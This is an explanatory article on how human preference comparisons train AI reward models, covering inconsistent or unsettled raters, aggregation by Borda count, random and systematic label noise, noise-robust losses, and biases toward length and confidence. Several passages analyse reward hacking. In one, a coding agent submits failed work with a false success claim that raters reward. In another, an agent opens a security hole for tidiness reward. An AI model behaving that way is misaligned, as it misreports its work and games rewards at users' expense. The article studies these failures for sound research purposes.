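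These experiments are small. Apart from the test that displayed the quantities, each group had only nine or ten people, all of whom had learned the true payoffs, which real raters don't know. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The training may have helped people understand the game, but the uneven exclusions also mean that the control group was more heavily selected.

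Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking raters about results and decisions separately, so that the software can learn both that winning the lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a mistake.

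## When raters have no settled preference

Training on comparisons assumes that raters already have a preference before they are asked. Suppose 100 people compare two reports that an AI agent wrote on the same question, a short one that is easy to follow and a long one that covers more ground, and 50 choose each. Under the standard formula, this split means that the reports have the same reward. But the reports may differ in a way that raters can't see, as nearly identical robot clips do. Half of the raters may want brevity while the other half want detail. Or each rater may have no settled view and pick whichever report a passing thought favours.

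### Telling the causes apart

Developers can narrow down the cause with follow-up questions:

| Cause of the even split | Same raters answer again | Short report gets a small, visible improvement | Raters get more time and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are equally good | Answers vary | Most choose the short report | Split stays even |
| Raters can't see the difference | Answers vary | Most choose the short report | One report pulls ahead |
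| Raters want different things | Answers stay the same | Few switch | Few switch |
| Raters have no settled view | Answers vary | Few switch | Answers may still vary |

As with the pen task, asking the same raters again helps to distinguish firm views from guesses.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a study in which people adjusted pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until the two seemed equally good. When the same people later had to choose, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension rather than pick at random. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a rater thinks one option is better overall.

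### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use small improvements to argue that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. In general:

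1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

A and B cannot be equal, because anything better than A would then also be better than B, which contradicts the third statement.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no room for this pattern. Suppose the agent corrects a wrong date in the short report. Raters prefer the corrected version to the original 95% of the time, but still split evenly when they compare either version with the long report. With the same number of answers for each pair, the best fit places the long report halfway between the two short ones:

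| Comparison | Raters' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected short report over original | 95% | 79% |
| Corrected short report over long report | 50% | 66% |
| Long report over original short report | 50% | 66% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the fit ranks the long report above one short version and below the other, although raters did neither.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call such pairs preferential gaps and cite experiments in which people have them. One alternative they list is to give each option several scores instead of one. With separate scores for brevity, coverage and correctness, the corrected report beats the original because it is better on one score and no worse on the others, while neither version beats the long report. A training algorithm would then need a further rule for options that the scores leave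 unranked.

### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that there is a fourth way for options to compare, which she calls being "on a par". For example, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. If a small change in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable, he is also comparable with everyone else in the series, including Michelangelo.

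This reasoning resembles the argument that losing one hair never makes a person bald, and many philosophers think that vagueness explains both. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether the legal career is better than the musical one, and a small improvement may not create one. *The Small Improvement Argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague.

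A third view is that one career is better and people don't know which. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes her case for parity as an argument by elimination, and ignorance is one of the explanations she rules out.

Thurstone's law shows that raters' choices alone can't rule out ignorance. Suppose the long report and the original short report have the same value, correcting the short report adds 0.1 to its value, and raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 1. The two short versions share almost all their text, so a rater's errors in judging them nearly cancel. If those errors have a correlation of 0.998, raters choose the corrected version 94% of the time. Their errors in judging the long report are independent of these, so they choose the corrected version over the long report only 53% of the time. This pattern looks like a preferential gap, even though every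 report has a definite value.

For developers, the explanations differ mainly in whether further investigation would help. If raters don't know which report is better, they may be able to find out with more time, or experts may be able to tell. If the reports are on a par, neither is better, and training the policy to favour one would impose a choice that the raters didn't make.

Such pairs can also hide a gradual decline when raters compare each new policy only with the one before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem for a person who keeps switching careers. She could move from music to a slightly worse legal career, and then to a slightly worse musical one, without ever taking an option that seemed worse than the one she was leaving. A policy could likewise alternate between short and long reports while both kinds get worse. Comparing new reports with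 older ones of the same kind would reveal the decline.

### When the method of asking changes the answer

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that comparisons reveal a fixed preference: people rank the same options differently depending on how somebody asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in a Las Vegas casino in the early 1970s with pairs of bets such as these, in chips worth 25 cents:

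| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% set a higher price for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

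Slovic explains that when people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and designed their own to deal with 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted. In a later study, only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the other 90% arose because people valued the bets differently when pricing than when choosing.

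Asking people to choose also affects which preference they express. In another experiment, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in so that the two seemed equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic concluded that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they work out a trade-off. If people do the same when they compare AI agents, a rater who cares most about correctness may give too little weight to cost or delay.

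### Side by side and alone

People's ranking of two options can also reverse when each person sees only one of them, even if the question stays the same. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more, though that difference on its own was only weakly significant.

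Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report a direct test with 202 students and two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003%, against 0.01%), while the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Some students also learned that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average price they offered:

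| What students saw | Player with less distortion | Player that holds more discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one player needed the range to tell whether its distortion was good or bad. When they were given it, the reversal disappeared.

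This matters for AI training because raters usually compare two results, while a user receives one. A rater who sees a report with 40 sources next to one with 20 will easily notice the difference. A user who reads only the second report may not know whether 20 is a lot, but will notice a rude sentence or a broken link. Training on comparisons could therefore produce reports that list more sources but are worse in ways that matter more to users.

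But comparing results side by side is sometimes better than judging them one at a time. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, and they were surely right, since anyone can throw away the broken pieces. Similarly, code with fewer security holes benefits users even if they don't notice the difference. Separate judgements are more useful when a feature matters only through the user's experience, but comparisons are better for features that help people whether or not they notice them.

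Developers could also give raters who judge single results a reference range, as in the CD-player test. The participants in these experiments were mostly students imagining purchases, so the effect may be larger or smaller among raters of AI agents.

### Combining raters who want different things

Even if every rater has a firm preference, the learned reward has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity.

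They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each high-income student 1 in wasted time and gives each low-income student a benefit of 10. If 80% of students have high incomes, the average effect is

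0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

The chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximise the average benefit. But 80% of raters choose the answer that leaves it out, so that answer gets the higher fitted reward. If the benefit to low-income students were only 2, the average effect of mentioning the grant would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, yet every rater would make the same choice as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

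They also prove what the standard method does instead. If every pair of options is equally likely to come up and data is unlimited, it ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people choose it over the others. Suppose that there are three possible answers and the majority is smaller. Of the raters, 60% prefer no mention of the grant to a brief mention, and a brief mention to a long section. The other 40% prefer a brief mention to a long section, and a long section to no mention:

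| Answer | Chosen over no mention | Chosen over brief mention | Chosen over long section | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief mention | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long section | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief mention wins, although a majority prefers no mention to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The result here may be fairer to the minority, but the method doesn't measure how much the grant matters to them. The outcome also depends on which answers the developers happened to include, since no mention would win 60 to 40 without the long section.

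Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority claimed to prefer the long section to the brief mention, the brief mention's average would fall to 40% and the long section's would rise to 50%. The option of no mention would then win with 60%.

Adding up how strongly people feel would create the opposite danger. Suppose a change benefits 95% of users by 5 each, and the other 5% report a loss of 100 each. The average is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so 5% of users can block the change and have a reason to exaggerate their loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the standard method ranks options by average benefit when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the grant matters far more to one group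 than to the other.

They propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version uses Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each answer, so a wide spread indicates that raters judged it by conflicting standards. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The software was not given the standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary learned reward scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13% in the better version, while agreement with raters' choices about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

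Using the low end is a decision about whose judgement counts, because it gives the most weight to the standard by which an answer does worst. That suits harmful requests, but it could make a chatbot avoid anything a few people dislike.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better ways of combining preferences would leave a deeper problem, which is that a preference shows which option somebody favours but not why. This makes it a poor guide to situations the person has not considered. People form preferences from reasons and values, and may form different ones as they learn or their circumstances change. Someone who has adapted to an oppressive environment may want very little. An AI system could also satisfy people by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar objection, that knowing a system satisfies expressed preferences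 doesn't tell us whether it respects people's agency or shapes their wishes to gain their compliance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that raters mostly don't report what they want for themselves. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard, so it can be a mistake to combine such answers as if they measured personal benefit. It can also be a mistake to treat what people want as a standard. Many users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, for example, but that doesn't settle whether it should write them. The researchers would train AI systems to meet standards that suit their role, such as those for a good assistant, and would have the people affected negotiate those standards.

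The argument for still relying on people's choices is that considered choices are the best evidence available, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of it. They agree that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality. They favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions made after longer thought, and they treat raters' choices as data from which software can learn a standard. Psychological research also gives the argument some support. Slovic reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. He also cites a proposal that researchers should help people build a defensible view instead of trying to uncover an existing one.

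That defence is strongest when reflection brings a person's answers closer together. It is weaker when someone's values change without their learning anything new, because the new preference is no better informed than the old one. But written standards also depend on human choices, since raters still have to judge whether an answer meets a standard, and somebody has to decide what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

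The two approaches differ most clearly when a user faces a hard choice, such as Raz's choice between law and music. Raters comparing an answer that recommends law with one that recommends music may have no settled preference. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a good assistant would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which career is better. Raters could then compare how well each answer does that, which they may find much easier.

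## How random rating errors change the learned reward

Raters with a settled preference still make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, losing concentration or overlooking a detail. If the mistakes are random, most answers still favour the better option, so enough answers should reveal it. But training software also uses the answers to estimate how much better that option is, and random mistakes can distort this estimate however many answers are collected.

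### Large differences shrink most

The simplest assumption is that chance reverses every answer with the same probability, the noise rate ε. If raters would choose option A with probability p without these flips, they actually choose it at the rate

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The adjusted formula in the 2017 experiment is the case ε = 0.05. The table shows what happens at ε = 0.2 if the software ignores the flips and fits the plain Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1:

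| Choice rate without flips | Choice rate with flips | True gap in reward | Learned gap | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Random rating errors preserve which option in a pair is preferred as long as the error rate ε is below one half, because any choice rate above 50% stays above 50%. However, they shrink the gaps in the learned reward. With ε = 0.2, raters choose even an overwhelmingly better option at most 80% of the time, so the reward gap inferred from any comparison is at most ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

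Random rating errors can change which risks an agent takes. Suppose a poor result has a reward of 0, and without errors raters would prefer a decent result to it 90% of the time and an excellent result to it 99% of the time. The true rewards for the decent and excellent results are then 2.20 and 4.60. A coin toss between the excellent and the poor result is worth 2.30 on average, slightly more than a guaranteed decent result. If 20% of the ratings are flipped at random, the learned rewards are only 1.05 and 1.35. The coin toss then appears to be worth 0.67, so the agent chooses the guaranteed decent result.

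### What flips cost in extra answers

Flips also make each answer less informative. If raters prefer the better of two close options at a rate of 50% plus a small lead, flips multiply that lead by 1 − 2ε. The number of answers needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply the number of answers needed by about

1/(1 − 2ε)²

| Noise rate | Answers needed, compared with no flips | What 100,000 answers are worth |
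|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

For example, a reliable majority on the two 200-step runs, where each rater was right 60% of the time, needs about 65 raters without flips and about 185 if 20% of ratings are flipped. For clearer pairs, the number grows slightly more in proportion but stays small, rising from 3 to 11 at 90% accuracy. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for training a language model with a method that corrects for flips. The proof assumes a simple type of policy and training examples that cover all the relevant features of the answers.

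Developers often pay several raters to judge each pair and keep the majority's answer. With five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

Using the majority of five answers instead of a single answer raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, at five times the cost. It also discards whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2, which is evidence of how close the two options are. If the software treats the majority's answer as one person's, it learns a reward gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. For a pair that individuals judge correctly 90% of the time, it learns 4.75 instead of 2.20. Majority voting therefore roughly doubles the gaps, while random flips shrink them. Developers can avoid this by keeping all five answers and counting each one in the loss.

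### When some qualities are harder to judge

Errors do more damage when raters judge some qualities less reliably than others. Suppose a coding agent can close a security hole, which is worth 2, or tidy up a file, which is worth 1. Raters easily notice tidiness and judge it with a choice sharpness of β = 1. They can barely see security and judge it with β = 0.25. If two programs differ only in the security hole, raters choose the safer one σ(0.25 × 2) = 62% of the time. If the programs differ only in tidiness, they choose the tidier one σ(1) = 73% of the time. Software that assumes β = 1 throughout takes these rates at face value:

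| Improvement | True value | Learned value with 20% uniform flips | Learned value when security is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the security hole | 2 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Tidy the file | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |

When ratings are flipped at the same rate in every comparison, closing the security hole still earns more learned reward than tidying the file. When security is hard to see, an agent with time for only one improvement tidies the file instead. It would even open a new hole to make the file tidier, gaining 0.5 in learned reward and losing 1 in true reward.

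Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives more precise estimates of the 62% and the 73%. Majority voting doesn't solve it either. With five raters per pair, the majority is right 72% of the time about security and 88% of the time about tidiness, so the software learns values of 0.95 and 1.95.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several kinds of error that depend on the pair being compared. In one, a flipped label becomes more likely as the two trajectories grow more alike, and in another, as their predicted returns get closer. The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for raters making more mistakes when returns are close. It mispredicts errors when the difficulty of a comparison depends on something other than the gap in reward, such as whether a quality is visible on screen.

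### What inconsistent answers reveal

Inconsistent ratings can be useful to developers because, as the thermostat example showed, raters who never made mistakes would reveal the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. A 62% choice rate is evidence of a weak preference if raters could see clearly what they were comparing. But raters with a strong preference and a poor view can produce the same rate.

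Laidlaw and Russell (2021) make a related point about hard decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every test were conclusive, a cautious doctor with c = 0.1 and a reluctant one with c = 0.9 would treat exactly the same patients, so nobody could learn c by watching them. If a patient had a 40% chance of a heart attack, only the cautious doctor would treat, so an observer could tell the two apart.

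Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find c depends on how many cases fall near the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their formula gives 74 decisions to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They also show that an observer can sometimes recover c from the decisions of a doctor who uses only part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate.

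This supports the value of inconsistent ratings only by analogy, because the doctor in the model is uncertain about the facts but always makes the same decision on the same evidence. The observer also has to know how likely a heart attack was in each case. Similarly, software learning from ratings would need to know how clearly the raters could see each quality, which the software in the coding example gets wrong.

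### Experiments with deliberately corrupted answers

Researchers measure the effect of rating errors by deliberately adding them to a dataset. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summaries and chatbot replies in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used them to generate preferences with a chosen error rate, and trained a smaller language model on those preferences. They then measured the smaller model's win rate, which is how often its answers scored higher than the answers it gave before this training.

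Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model overall at 45% noise, but made it worse at 50%, where the answers contained no information. The formula for how much data is needed at each noise level predicts this kind of steep decline, since going from 40% to 45% noise removes three quarters of the remaining information. The exact thresholds are mainly of historical interest because the trained model had only 770 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots.

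Robots may be more sensitive to wrong labels. Rajaram and colleagues cite studies of simulated robots and similar agents in which 10% wrong labels significantly harmed performance. One possible reason is that those experiments often use a few hundred or a few thousand answers, while Gao and colleagues had hundreds of thousands.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of error and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate. This doesn't show that the kind of error is unimportant, because none of the three made one quality harder to judge than another. The kind of error did affect whether filtering the data helped. Discarding pairs with an uncertain answer helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The filter was also unrealistically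 good, because it identified uncertain pairs using the same scores that defined the correct answers.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Their raters had graded each pair on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers replaced between 25% and 100% of these labels with random ones and measured how often the reward model gave the better of two answers a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test. A random label points in the right direction as often as in the wrong one, so replacing every label corresponds to a noise rate of 50%, not 100%:

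| Labels replaced at random | Approximate noise rate | All questions | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84% | 94% | 73% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80% | 93% | 68% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% | 89% | 64% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72% | 87% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 53% | 54% | 44% |

The noise rates in the table include only the errors the researchers added and leave out ties. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the labels, the reward model still recognised the better answer in ordinary chat but performed close to chance on hard questions. This fits the theory, since subtle differences take the most data to learn. A developer who looked only at the average score could miss the drop on hard questions.

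Small differences in the table may be due to luck. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one grade, and the score was higher with all the labels moved (85%) than with three quarters of them moved (81%). They describe the method as robust to this kind of error, but moving a label by one grade never turns "better" into "worse". They also tested only their own method under noise, so the results don't show whether the usual loss would have done worse.

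### Correcting the loss for flips

If developers know the noise rate, they can correct for it. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss for each answer with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss of the answer given − ε × loss of the opposite answer]/(1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let a be the loss of the answer that the rater intended and b the loss of the opposite one. With probability 1 − ε the software receives the intended answer, and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it receives the opposite answer, and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. On average, the terms with b cancel:

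[(1 − ε)² − ε²] × a/(1 − 2ε) = a

The correction makes the average loss the same as if nobody had made a mistake. In effect, it converts an observed rate q into (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 74% back into 90% when the error rate ε is 0.2. Learning the reward still requires more answers than it would if raters made no errors.

The method assumes that the noise rate is known, the same for every pair and below 50%. Overestimating the rate can be worse than ignoring the noise. Suppose raters would choose A 90% of the time without flips, but a real noise rate of 10% lowers the observed rate to 82%. Software that assumes 20% noise calculates the original rate as (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6 = 103%. No reward gap can produce a probability above 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows without limit. The same thing can happen with the right noise rate if a pair has only one answer and the network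 can fit each pair separately, because a single answer gives an observed rate of 100%. Developers therefore have to limit how large the learned gaps can get.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a language model that had to write positive film reviews. They removed the closest pairs, then reversed 40% of the remaining labels. The reviews scored 0.99 on average with the corrected loss, as high as with clean labels, and 0.88 with the usual loss. When they trained a separate reward model first, the scores were 0.94 with the correction and 0.78 without it.

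Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later reported less encouraging results in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They added random flips to the preferences in two chatbot datasets and set the noise rate in the corrected loss to the true flip rate. With 40% flips, the corrected loss had win rates of 79.7% and 55.2%, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for the usual loss. An unbiased loss may therefore bring little practical benefit even when the noise rate is known.

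### Where a noise rate could come from

In practice, nobody supplies the noise rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on answers set aside for testing. Another approach is to estimate it from how often raters disagree, which Rajaram and colleagues put at around 25%. The calculation used for the GDPval experts converts this to a noise rate of about 15%, if every pair has a right answer and raters err independently. But raters also disagree because options are close or because they want different things, so the rate of uniform flips is probably lower. Developers could measure that rate more directly by including pairs with an obvious answer, since nearly all mistakes on those pairs would be accidents.

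Published noise figures need checking before anyone puts them into these formulas. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report estimated noise ratios for five public datasets, ranging from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, with HH-RLHF at 39%. These percentages are the shares of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that finds labels that look doubtful given a model's predictions. The researchers did not check them against known correct answers.

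For HH-RLHF they count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs that Gao and colleagues report. This suggests that they labelled each answer separately as good or bad instead of keeping pairs together. An answer that won its comparison only because the alternative was terrible would then count as good, and software could flag that label as an error even though the rater made no mistake.

Other results also show that the highest figures aren't rates of uniform flips. If chance had reversed 48% of the labels in SHP, no model could be expected to predict more than 52% of them, but Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that predicted 74%. For HH-RLHF the limit would be 61%, but they cite AI judges that matched 70% to 72% of the labels. The Cleanlab figures may help developers find doubtful samples, but they don't measure how often raters were wrong.

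### Losses that don't need the noise rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the problem with a different type of loss. Let z be the learned reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K, such as the sigmoid loss ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), where K is 1. If chance reverses a share ε of the answers, the average loss becomes

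(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Randomly flipping comparisons only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same rewards minimise the loss at any error rate below 50%.

They extend this to unequal error rates. Suppose raters are wrong 10% of the time when the answer on the left is better and 30% of the time when the answer on the right is better. The loss depends only on which answer won, so swapping the two answers, along with the labels, in a random half of the pairs doesn't change it. If the better answer was originally on each side equally often, the error rate after swapping is 20% for both sides.

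The argument works if the side an answer appears on is independent of the answer itself. Suppose raters would choose A over B 45% of the time, never make a mistake when they prefer the left answer, and reverse 30% of their choices when they prefer the right one. If A is always on the left, they choose it 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 61.5% of the time, and reshuffling the answers afterwards can't reveal that most of them prefer B. If A appears on each side half the time, they choose it 46.5% of the time, which correctly ranks B above A. Nishimori and colleagues also consider raters who favour the answers of a particular AI model. Swapping sides can't remove that preference, because these raters favour the model's answer on either side.

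In their first experiment, the option with the higher reward was the larger of two handwritten digits. After training on 10,000 pairs, the reward networks identified the larger digit at these rates:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (logistic) | 90% | 74% | 58% |
| Sigmoid | 91% | 86% | 69% |

With unlimited data, the usual loss would also get the order right. It probably did worse here because the network memorized individual wrong labels. On the two chatbot datasets, the sigmoid loss had win rates 2.5 and 5.2 points higher than the usual loss when 40% of labels were flipped. It was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so only part of its lead comes from tolerance to noise.

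The drawback is that the learned reward no longer shows how much better one option is. The sigmoid loss for a pair is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is as large as possible, whether 60% or 90% of raters agree. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for training to improve a policy that gives single answers. An agent that has to weigh risks or add up rewards over many steps also needs to know how much better one option is.

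They acknowledge that their guarantee requires unlimited data and an error rate that is the same for every pair, although people are more likely to mislabel similar answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead gives each pair its own probability of being mislabelled. As that probability rises to 50%, the pair's influence on training falls to zero. Above 50%, the label is treated as wrong, and training can favour the answer the rater rejected. This requires a good estimate for each pair, usually from a single judgement. If the estimate comes from patterns in other raters' answers, a correct judgement may be treated as an error when a rater notices a security hole that most people miss.

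## How systematic rating errors change the learned reward

Random mistakes shrink the gaps between learned rewards, but the better option still gets the higher reward. When many raters make the same mistake, the worse option can get the higher reward, and collecting more comparisons only increases statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

### Why more answers don't help

Suppose a coding agent can hand in honest partial work, worth 3, or failed work with a note claiming success, worth 2. Raters don't run the code, and without realising it they add 1.5 for the claim. To them the failed work looks worth 3.5. With β = 1, they choose it with probability

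σ(3.5 − 3) = σ(0.5) ≈ 62%

Without the bias, only 27% of raters would choose the failed work. With 100 answers, the observed rate has a 95% chance of falling between about 53% and 72%. With 10,000 answers, the range narrows to 61% to 63%. More answers therefore bring the software's estimate closer to the failed work being better by 0.5, when it is worse by 1. Majority voting increases the error, since a majority of five raters picks the failed work 72% of the time and a majority of 101 picks it 99% of the time.

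High agreement between raters does not rule out this or any other shared mistake. If the claim added 4 instead of 1.5, raters would choose the failed work 95% of the time and agree with each other 91% of the time.

The bias also distorts the learned reward when only some raters have it. If half of them add 1.5 for the claim, 45% of all answers favour the failed work. The honest work still gets the higher learned reward, but by 0.22 instead of 1.

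Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish a shift in raters' average judgement from a correlation between raters. Averaging doesn't remove the shift, even if every rater works independently, as in the example. Correlation makes each extra rater less informative. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters give an average about as precise as nine independent ones would, and no number of raters can give one more precise than ten independent ones would. A bad week at a labelling company might push its raters' answers in either direction, so data from other weeks would even it out, but that data wouldn't correct a shift that persists.

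### Longer answers

In WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions, raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. This weak preference is equivalent to adding about 0.23 to the longer answer's reward. But when Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons for *A Long Way to Go* (2023), its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length.

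The two figures are compatible because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how much the score rises as answers get longer. The reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the choices left out of its training data, so it had learned little, and much of what it had learned was to favour length. Its most confident predictions favoured the longer answer, whether they were right or wrong. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. This reduced the correlation to −0.13, but it also reduced accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing.

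They also trained a language model with a reward based only on how close its answers came to a target length. AI judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. The judges may themselves favour long answers, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the learned reward.

Longer answers often contain more, so some of the 55.7% is probably reasonable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates one quality at a time by using AI to rewrite the same answer, for example making it vague and then specific again at roughly the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher, length can't be the reason.

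### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. After they removed answers in which the model refused the request, the shares with a factual error were:

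| Style of answer | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

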